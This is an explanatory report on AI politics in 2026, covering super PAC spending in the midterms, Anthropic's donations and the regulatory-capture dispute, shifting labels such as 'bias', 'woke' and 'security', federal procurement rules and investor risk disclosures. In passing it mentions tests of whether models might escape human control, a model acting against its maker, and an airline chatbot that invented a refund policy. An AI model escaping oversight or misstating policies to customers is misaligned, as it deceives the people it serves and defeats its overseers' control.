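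Leading the Future's attack on Bores probably backfired if its aim was to keep AI out of the news. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in the single digits before the super PAC got involved. Bores said after the race that all this money had drawn more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both had reasons to say so, and some of the attention came from money on Bores's side. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports that three quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy AI safety advocates. But other candidates may also have learned that $15 million of support isn't always enough to save a candidate.

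The big networks pulled back after the primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, as of late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's biggest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where the winning Democrat called the candidate the group backed "Data Center Darline". The table below combines these reports with race-by-race figures from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

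| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost to another supporter of AI rules |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout won the primary, then lost |
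| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, about $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost to El-Sayed |
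| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Ohio and Kansas Senate | Tomorrow Together, $2.5 million against Jon Husted (R) and Roger Marshall (R) | Both lost |

Money from both sides of the AI debate went to Republicans who lost. Public First did badly in Alabama, where it supported a Republican, and well in Colorado, where it opposed one. That suggests party mattered more than positions on AI. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Hashim didn't think AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

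### Why win rates prove so little

A group can win nearly every race it enters by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake's spokesman told reporters that it won about 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

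Leading the Future's early victories were similar. It spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Texas Republican, and both won their primaries outright. Transformer notes that a Texas primary goes to a runoff unless a candidate wins more than half the vote, so neither race can have been close. The spending may still buy goodwill with members of Congress in safe seats, but these wins provide almost no evidence about whether the ads changed any votes.

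Tomorrow Together's record looks more impressive. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it won all six races it spent in, and it had chosen swing districts and difficult Senate seats. If the races had been independent coin tosses, the chance of winning all six would have been 1 in 64, or 1.6%. But it backed a Democrat in every race, in a very good year for Democrats. If the national mood alone gave each candidate an 85% chance, all six would win about 38% of the time (0.85⁶) without any ads. The races also weren't independent, since the same national swing helped all six candidates, which makes a sweep even more likely.

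Tomorrow Together also started late. Curi reported the House ads only five days before the election, when many people had already voted. Testing whether the ads worked would require comparing these districts with similar ones where no such ads ran, ideally after choosing at random which districts got them.

### Anthropic's donations

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. When Anthropic announced the first gift, it argued that AI companies have a responsibility to support good rules and that far more money was going to groups that opposed such rules.

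Sledge reports that Anthropic doesn't allow its gifts to Public First Action to be spent on elections. The gifts can still affect elections, because $20 million for lobbying and public education can free up $20 million from other donors for campaigns. Since the nonprofit doesn't have to name those donors, outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's money affected the elections.

Critics think Anthropic is buying the rules it prefers. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) argues that calling for regulation is good publicity for Anthropic, which doesn't want to lose control of that regulation. Lansing cites a Politico report from October that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

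Some of Lansing's evidence is weaker than it looks. Lansing treats the number 50 as damning, but California's SB 53 already uses more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in its definition of catastrophic risk. Lansing also writes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53, but doesn't mention that Anthropic came to favor SB 1047 after winning some changes. The rules Anthropic wants would also bind Anthropic, as the company warns its investors.

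A company can benefit from a rule that binds it if complying costs its rivals more. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and tests its models for dangerous abilities, so a law requiring both would be cheap for it and expensive for a company starting from nothing. Anthropic can sincerely want these rules and also gain from them, and we can't tell from its donations which motive is stronger. A better test is whether it supports rules that would hurt it, such as audits by people it didn't choose or a government power to stop its releases. The bill it promoted in October includes that power, though only for an imminent danger.

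### Whether politicians were afraid of the money

In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, Wilkins (September 2026) argued that neither party would take on the AI industry because it spends huge sums to defeat people who want to regulate it. Wilkins cites a Politico poll in which 62% of Americans said they would stop working on AI if they saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins concludes that a pro-AI presidential candidate would be "crushed" by an anti-AI one, but this would be true only if people chose a candidate based on AI.

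Candidates spoke openly about the technology industry in general. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads on "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor between July and the end of October, including 86% of toss-up Senate races. It counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. Candidates in close races had the most to lose from a late attack, so they should have been the most careful if fear of industry money had kept politicians silent. Sherrod Brown had particular reason to be careful, having lost his Senate seat in 2024 after Fairshake spent heavily against him. Newton's *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026) reports that he still called his opponent "the face of data centers". He won despite $64 million in crypto spending on the other side.

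These ads usually weren't about AI safety, though. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to run on this message, searched for ads using terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "online safety". Most of the ads it found blamed technology companies for high prices or corruption. So fear could still explain why candidates said less about testing frontier models than about electricity bills.

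Public First's own ads are a reason to doubt that fear of the industry's money keeps AI safety out of campaigns. The group had plenty of money of its own, and large majorities agreed with its position, so it could have campaigned on AI safety in every ad it bought. It mostly chose other subjects, probably because it expected them to win more votes. That is consistent with how few voters named AI as what drove their vote.

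Across the whole campaign, voters' other priorities seem to explain more of the silence than fear of super PACs does, though fear may still have mattered in particular cases. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores could reasonably decide to sponsor a different bill. Trump's friendliness toward AI companies probably explains Republicans' silence better than any super PAC does.

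### Plans for 2028

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, so it will need new donations to match its 2026 budget. Transformer, which covers AI policy, nevertheless reports that the AI money groups are preparing for a huge campaign. The report is part of its series on 2028 as "the AI election".

Both parties have begun to set out their positions in the same series. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, argues that Republicans can help the US win the AI race safely. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Congress should act before the presidential election, so that the next president inherits a working system. She is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require developers to report near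 misses as well as serious incidents. The new version would also let the government pause a model if its developer fails to adequately address a catastrophic risk.

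## How labels such as bias, ideology and security change who listens

The ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" showed Texans whose side he was on without describing his views on AI. A label can likewise link an unfamiliar policy to a side people already know, and many of them then judge the side instead of the policy.

Suppose Ruth wants the government to test AI, and a new bill would require those tests. If she hears it described as a bill on "third-party evaluation of frontier models", she may not realize that it's about testing. If a news anchor calls it a national security bill, she'll probably assume that both parties can accept it. If the anchor calls it a "woke AI" bill, she can guess who supports it, and she may form an opinion before she learns what it would do.

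Relying on labels is often sensible, because few people have time to study model evaluations, and knowing who backs a bill is a decent clue to whether you'd like it. But people can rely on labels even when they have the details. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students descriptions of welfare policies and told some of them which party supported each one. Liberal students backed even a harsh policy if they thought Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed even a generous one if they thought Republicans did. The students mostly believed the policy's content had persuaded them.

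### How state legislators came to split over AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in December 2021, when AI had few party labels attached to it. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129, from 44 states, completed the survey. About two thirds of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no clear party difference. When asked to choose between AI's promise for innovation and its social and ethical risks, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said the risks were a major concern.

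The gaps opened when the survey named a particular use of AI.

| Use of AI | Democrats who said risks outweigh benefits | Republicans who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties were already fighting about policing and the military, so legislators had a side to take on those issues, but there was not yet a party line on self-driving cars. However, the survey's response rate was only about 2%, and only a third of the sample, or roughly 43 people, were Democrats. The margin of error on the Democrats' answers is therefore about 15 points, and only the gaps between the parties on police and weapons are large enough to trust.

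The parties also differed over how to regulate. Two thirds of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans, most of whom wanted a softer approach. Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely to support giving the government more capacity and expertise on AI. That expertise would matter for AI safety because the government needs people who understand the models it tests.

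Jacobson and colleagues also traced four state laws through hearings and votes. In 2019, Greg Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this or said cash bail was more unfair. Supporters then switched to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each fact about a defendant. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.

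The bill's requirements changed along with its label, so relabeling alone doesn't explain its success. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias, while the final version only required public access to information about how it worked. Supporters gained votes by dropping the requirement for proof. Bail companies, which stood to lose business if software replaced cash bail, also helped them and were heavily involved in writing the bill.

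In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties voted to require employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race to the state. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A year later, the state restricted facial recognition with some Republican support, including from vocal opponents of the insurance law, even though the facial recognition law was in some ways stricter.

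These cases fit the idea that the label "racial bias" turns AI into a dispute legislators already know, but other things changed along with the label. The Illinois amendment added paperwork for businesses. Ten insurance associations opposed the Colorado insurance law, while only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill and six academics supported it. Republicans may have been responding to the insurers rather than to the word "discrimination". Jacobson and colleagues treat the framing, the type of rule, the witnesses and the policy area as four separate triggers for party conflict, and four cases are too few to tell how much each one mattered.

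They call this practical skill "subsystem shopping". A person who wants an AI law can often choose to present it as a matter of policing, schools, insurance or technology, and each has its own lobbyists and partisan history. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it from becoming another argument about crime. The study looked only at laws that passed, so it can't show how many bills failed because they were given the wrong label.

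### Three things people call bias

The label "bias" has changed its meaning the most. People use it for at least three different complaints, and evidence for one usually doesn't support the others.

| Complaint | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment of groups | A hiring tool marks down women | Submit matched applications that differ only in sex |
| Slanted answers | A chatbot argues one party's case on taxes | Make the same request from each side and compare the answers |
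| Slanted makers | An AI company hires mostly from one party | Look at its staff, donations and lobbying |

Whether a model treats people unfairly, whether its answers lean left or right, and which party its developers support are separate questions. A hiring tool can treat women unfairly without producing any political text, and a chatbot that leans left on taxes can still score job applications fairly. A company full of Democrats could build a neutral model if it tried. A company full of Republicans could build a left-leaning one by accident, since a model picks up many of its opinions from the text it trains on.

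President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed bias next to discrimination among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse. The order used "bias" mainly to mean unequal treatment. Conservatives were by then complaining about slanted answers, and in February 2024 Google gave them an example. Its Gemini model drew people of many races when asked for pictures of Vikings or America's founders. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people to avoid one kind of bias, but it introduced another because the tuning also applied to requests where a range made no historical sense.

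News coverage applied the idea of bias to very different complaints. When Allaham and colleagues sorted American articles by the risks they described, 36.1% of those from right-wing outlets fell under "discrimination and toxicity", compared with 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets. The right-wing articles covered topics such as Gemini's images of America's founders and chatbots that favored leftists, while the left-wing ones described mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant Black woman after a false facial recognition match. The higher percentage for right-wing outlets therefore doesn't show that the right worried more about discrimination in hiring and lending.

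"Misuse" had a similar double meaning. It was the risk right-wing outlets mentioned most often, in 43.1% of their articles, but the misuse they described included the government making AI "woke". These outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, and the sample ends in October 2024. Since then, the White House has adopted these outlets' use of the word "bias".

### What the "woke AI" order requires

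President Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), uses more measured language. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

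The order covers only what the government buys. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main ideology to keep out. Its definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, so some unequal treatment still counts as a problem. But the definition also includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", two of the ideas that people had used to explain why a hiring tool might mark down women or Black applicants. The order therefore treats building those ideas into a model as bias, whereas under the earlier meaning of the word, a developer who took them seriously was reducing bias.

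Other federal policy moved the same way. An April 2025 order told agencies to stop giving priority to "disparate impact" cases, which challenge unequal results without proof that anyone intended them. This matters a lot for AI because software has no intent. The budget office replaced the Biden administration's memos on buying AI that same month, according to a letter from the Department of Energy (2026). In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump complained that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results.

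The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out the details for companies that sell to the government. An agency must at least ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Most big AI companies already had all of this. The agency may also ask for more, including the developer's standing instructions to the model, the results of any political bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government.

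If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also says neutrality won't matter much for some purchases, such as a tool that summarizes cyberattacks. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

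The neutrality rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Developers may not "intentionally encode" political judgments, so a slant picked up from training data might not break that part of the rule. The order also lets vendors be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the model's instructions and test results. The accuracy rule could cause more trouble, because some true answers favor one party. A model that states such an answer plainly follows the accuracy rule, but an official might not consider the answer neutral.

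Technology companies objected when the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, tried to write the principles into contracts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of the draft. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models produce probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones. The alliance asked that companies be required to make commercially reasonable efforts instead.

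The companies got much of what they wanted. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared from the October version, along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Vendors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to keep their models factual. But the government can still suspend a model's use at any time. It can also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a term not defined clearly enough for vendors to know how to pass.

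That same month, the Pentagon went ahead with the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that an October 20 memo called compliance mandatory and gave purchasing staff templates for requiring it.

The October clause also requires federal vendors to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. AI safety advocates might have asked for such a requirement, though few would have chosen to put it in a policy that began as an attack on "woke AI".

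### The charge that Anthropic was using fear

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people in AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought that people who turned the light on AI would find a real creature that nobody fully understood.

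David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied the next day that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture" strategy based on "fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups. He later added that its agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules for the industry's benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal purpose of regulation, since an established company gains from rules that keep newcomers out. Spelled out, Sacks's argument has five premises:

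1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI.
2. Its warnings are the main reason that states regulate AI.
3. The rules hurt startups more than they hurt Anthropic.
4. Anthropic wants this to happen.
5. The rules would also make AI models "woke".

The second premise is probably the weakest. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but one company's support for one transparency law can't explain the hundreds of other AI bills that states considered that year. A better version would include the donors and advocacy groups who share Anthropic's worries, among them Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company. They had real influence on bills about frontier models but much less on the rest.

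Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. A week after Sacks's first post, Dario Amodei published a longer reply. He wrote that Anthropic had praised much of the administration's AI plan and held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. He said the company would prefer one national standard to separate state laws, but supported SB 53 because Congress hadn't produced one. He also denied wanting to harm startups, which are among Anthropic's most important customers, and noted that SB 53 exempted smaller companies.

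We can check the exemption against the third premise, because capture only works if the rules cost rivals more. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Suppose compliance costs a developer a hypothetical $5 million a year. Anthropic, whose yearly revenue rate Amodei put at about $7 billion, would spend 0.07% of its revenue on compliance. A rival that had just reached $500 million would spend 1%, fourteen times the share.

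| Company | Yearly revenue | Direct cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in October 2025 | $7 billion | $5 million | 0.07% |
| A rival just over the threshold | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| A startup that builds on other companies' models | $20 million | Nothing | 0% |

The startup might still pay slightly higher prices. If Anthropic passed the whole $5 million on to its customers, a startup that spent $100,000 a year on Anthropic's models would pay about $71 more. So SB 53 costs the companies Sacks said he was defending almost nothing. It could give Anthropic a small advantage over a mid-sized rival that trains its own frontier models, but very few companies are in that position, and a cost of 1% of revenue wouldn't drive one out of the market.

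Sacks's charge would fit other rules better. A licensing system like the one Sam Altman proposed in 2023 could keep a newcomer from releasing anything until an agency approved it, and a large company could wait more easily. Colorado's original AI Act covered far more businesses than SB 53, including many that only used AI. Sacks could also argue that once a state has a law for the largest developers, legislators will lower the threshold. They may, but his complaint would then be about a future law.

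Whether Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI depends on how serious they are, and arguing about motives can't settle that. Sacks's motives can be questioned too, since his firm invests in startups. Sacks may be right that regulation would hurt startups, and Clark may be right about the dangers of AI, whatever either man stands to earn.

The fifth premise mixes up two kinds of state law. Some, like Colorado's, are about unequal treatment, while SB 53 is about catastrophic risk and doesn't tell developers what their models should say about race, sex or politics. Amodei answered this charge with evidence about slanted answers, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most of its competitors.

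The next month, Anthropic published its own test, which gave several models 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair were for the same kind of help but came from opposite political sides, and the test measured whether the models helped both sides equally well. Claude was even-handed about 95% of the time, close to Google's and xAI's models and ahead of OpenAI's. A weakness of the test is that a Claude model graded the responses.

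A later Washington Post test, which 商傳媒 summarizes, was less favorable to the company. On about 29 sensitive topics, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, both sides 47%, and only right-leaning arguments never. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned left on nearly every question. Claude had changed between the two tests, but the results could both be right even for a single model, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for a Democrat and a Republican and still lean left when someone asks it a question.

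However, testing a model's answers would not settle a complaint about the company that made it. When Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company in 2026, the dispute was over how the Pentagon could use its models, not over Claude's answers on subjects such as taxes.

### What went when "safety" went

In 2025, Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, in a speech that Jacobson and colleagues cite as a sign of the shift in American policy. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

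Britain kept most of its AI institute's work, but the government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still tests whether frontier models can help people with weapons and hacking, and whether they show signs that they might escape human control. It also has a new team on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child abuse. In July 2025 it announced £15 million for research on alignment, which is central to AI safety in the narrow sense.

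The American changes went further. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary agreements to test companies' models, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also took on assessing foreign models and opposing foreign rules it considered a burden on American companies. Months earlier, Wired had reported that new instructions to the institute's outside researchers dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and called for reducing "ideological bias".

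After the center dropped fairness between groups from its research priorities, it still tested models for another kind of bias. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives far more often than American models did. That is a reasonable test for slanted answers, but it doesn't measure fairness between groups.

After the name changes, the institutes in both countries kept working on dangerous capabilities but mostly dropped their work on unequal treatment. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might consider that a good trade. The new name may also have helped in Congress. A 2024 bill to make the American institute permanent failed, but it returned in a bipartisan draft after "safety" was removed from the title. Models also became more capable over those two years, which probably helped at least as much.

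The label "security" also made it easier for Trump to return to testing models before release. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by praising the removal of "bureaucratic constraints", then says that advanced AI creates new national security concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new way to attack the country. The order asks companies for a month of early access to their most advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

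The early government checks in Biden's revoked order had come back under a different label, but without the legal requirement.

The security label has drawbacks beyond the loss of work on bias. It fits dangers from outsiders, such as hackers and terrorists, better than it fits a model that acts against its own maker. It gives officials a reason to keep results secret, as the White House did with its framework for reviewing models. And if the main threat is China, a politician can reasonably conclude that American companies should build powerful AI faster.

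### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to the order, the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Politico described the change as a rebrand "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

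Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" changed no rules for AI companies. It defines Super Intelligence as what federal law already called artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That definition covers even spam filters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a legal definition.

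"Superintelligence" already meant AI far more capable than people, which is what Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban. A voter who hears that Sanders would ban superintelligence, and that the Education Department is teaching it to children, might think he wants to ban the AI tools children use for homework. Pollsters will have a similar problem, because people asked about banning superintelligence may now think of ChatGPT.

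Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that introduced a project on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions.

Most Democrats refused to use the new term. Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would use the new term only for systems close to actual superintelligence. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". If the new term catches on among his supporters, Ruth will be able to guess a speaker's party from which term they use.

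### Present harms against catastrophe

Some fierce arguments over labels are between people who all think AI is dangerous. One group studies harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of low-paid workers who label data, and tends to call its field AI ethics. Another group worries most about catastrophe and usually calls its field AI safety.

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when four researchers, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The four had written a well-known critique of language models, and they argued that the letter drew attention away from real dangers and toward imaginary ones. They also thought that talk of all-powerful machines flattered the companies and hid the fact that people make the decisions, so a firm that built a discriminatory system could blame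 runaway technology instead of its own choices.

People worried about catastrophe reply that a danger can be real before it hurts anyone, and that waiting for victims is a bad plan if the harm could be permanent. They add that many rules serve both causes. An outside auditor, an incident report or a protected whistleblower can reveal a discriminatory model as well as a dangerous one.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the disagreement. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Overall, participants remained more worried about present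 harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another, at least right after they read a headline. It's harder to say the same of governments, because their staff, money and legislative time are limited. When Britain told its institute to leave bias alone and concentrate on the most serious risks, it did roughly what the critics had predicted. But it could have given bias to another agency with its own budget, so worrying about catastrophe didn't make that choice necessary.

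Opponents often treat the two groups as one. Sacks's phrase about backdooring "Woke AI" linked the complaint about discrimination law to a company best known for warning about catastrophe. This is unfair to both groups, but it can work politically because it gives listeners who dislike either group a reason to distrust the other.

### How partisan AI has become

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, though that is recent. A 2019 survey cited by Jacobson and colleagues found Democrats more supportive of developing AI. Pew Research Center's surveys under President Biden generally found Republicans more worried than Democrats. By 2025, Pew found the parties level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. By September 2026, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that AI's risks were very serious.

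These questions differ, so the numbers don't form a proper trend. But the direction makes sense if people worry more about a technology when the other party is in charge of it, and Trump spent September dismissing the warnings as fearmongering. If this effect explains most of the gap, the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

The gap is smaller when pollsters ask about rules. More Republicans favored strict rules than opposed them in the Change Research poll, and ideology made no difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Republican voters seem less alarmed than Democrats but not much more opposed to regulation.

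Members of Congress often disagree about what the danger from AI is. *What Washington Says About AGI* names 21 members who appear to take human-level AI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. By its ratings, nine of the ten Democrats worry at least somewhat about safety, while six of the ten Republicans talk mainly or only about losing a race to China. Nancy Mace, for example, said that if the US fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

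The ratings are noisy, and some rest on very few statements, so the exact counts don't mean much. Party also overlaps with expertise. Three of the members most concerned about safety are Democrats with technical training (Bill Foster is a physicist, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying machine learning). They may worry because of their expertise rather than their party.

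Allaham and colleagues found no politicized language in press articles about AI systems failing or becoming dangerous, but outlets emphasized different risks depending on their politics. Left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction, losing control of civilization, and AI making people lonely. Conservative readers were therefore at least as likely as left-wing readers to read about the most extreme risks.

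Republicans who want strict AI rules usually start from something conservatives already care about. Josh Hawley, who has worked on AI bills with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, says that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed state AI protections in December 2025 and defended states' right to pass them. The Institute for Family Studies approaches AI out of concern for children. None of them needed the vocabulary of AI safety researchers, and using it would probably have lost some of them supporters.

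Such allies can agree that companies should have to test their models, but they will find it harder to agree on what to test for. Hawley's voters and Blumenthal's might want an auditor to check for quite different kinds of bias. Idaho's legislators got past that problem by removing the bias test from the bill.

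## How AI risk reaches investors through disclosure, shareholder votes and insurance

Federal law requires companies that sell shares to the American public to tell investors about *material* risks, so they have less freedom than politicians to stay silent about AI. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It added in 1988 that, for events that may never happen, judges should weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

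For a company worth $1 billion, a 1% chance of destruction has the same expected cost as a 50% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit. A possible catastrophe can therefore belong in a company's filings even if its managers think it very unlikely.

### Why the lists are so long

When a company first sells shares to the public, it files an S-1, which includes a section of "risk factors". If the company leaves out a material risk, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without having to prove that anyone meant to mislead them, whereas including a risk that never materializes only adds a paragraph to the filing.

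A lawyer might think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that leaving out a paragraph leads to a $50 million lawsuit. That's still an expected cost of $50,000, far more than it costs to write the paragraph, so the lawyer includes it, along with a few hundred others. Even if everything on the list is true, it can be a poor guide to what the company's managers fear most, because the rules don't require a company to rank its risks by importance or say how likely each one is.

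The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) knows that companies' lists of risks are too long, and since 2020 it has required a short summary whenever the risk section runs past 15 pages.

Readers learn more from reports of actual incidents than from lists of possible ones. Federal appeals judges have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a problem as something that could happen when it already had. Companies therefore have a strong reason to disclose incidents that have occurred.

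### What most companies mean by AI risk

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed at least one material AI risk in their annual filings rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to the Conference Board, a business research group.

AI risk disclosures rose sixfold in two years because many companies started using AI and their lawyers saw other companies disclosing its risks. The danger to these companies did not increase by the same amount.

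The most common worry was reputation, which 38% of the companies named in 2025, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Legal and regulatory risks also came up often. A typical reputational problem was Air Canada's in 2024, when a tribunal made the airline honor a refund policy its chatbot had invented. The airline had to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, but news outlets around the world covered the story.

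The AI risks these companies disclose have little to do with catastrophe. Most of the companies use AI rather than build it, and they worry that it will damage their reputations, leak their customers' data or get them sued. Cybersecurity is the disclosed risk closest to AI safety, since criminals can use a frontier model to break into a company's systems. A pension fund manager who read all 500 filings would learn much more about chatbots than about whether AI might kill people.

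### Anthropic's filing

The makers of frontier models have to consider that their own products could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered mock risk factors for the company's coming share sale, including a warning to investors that there was no guarantee its products wouldn't bring down civilization.

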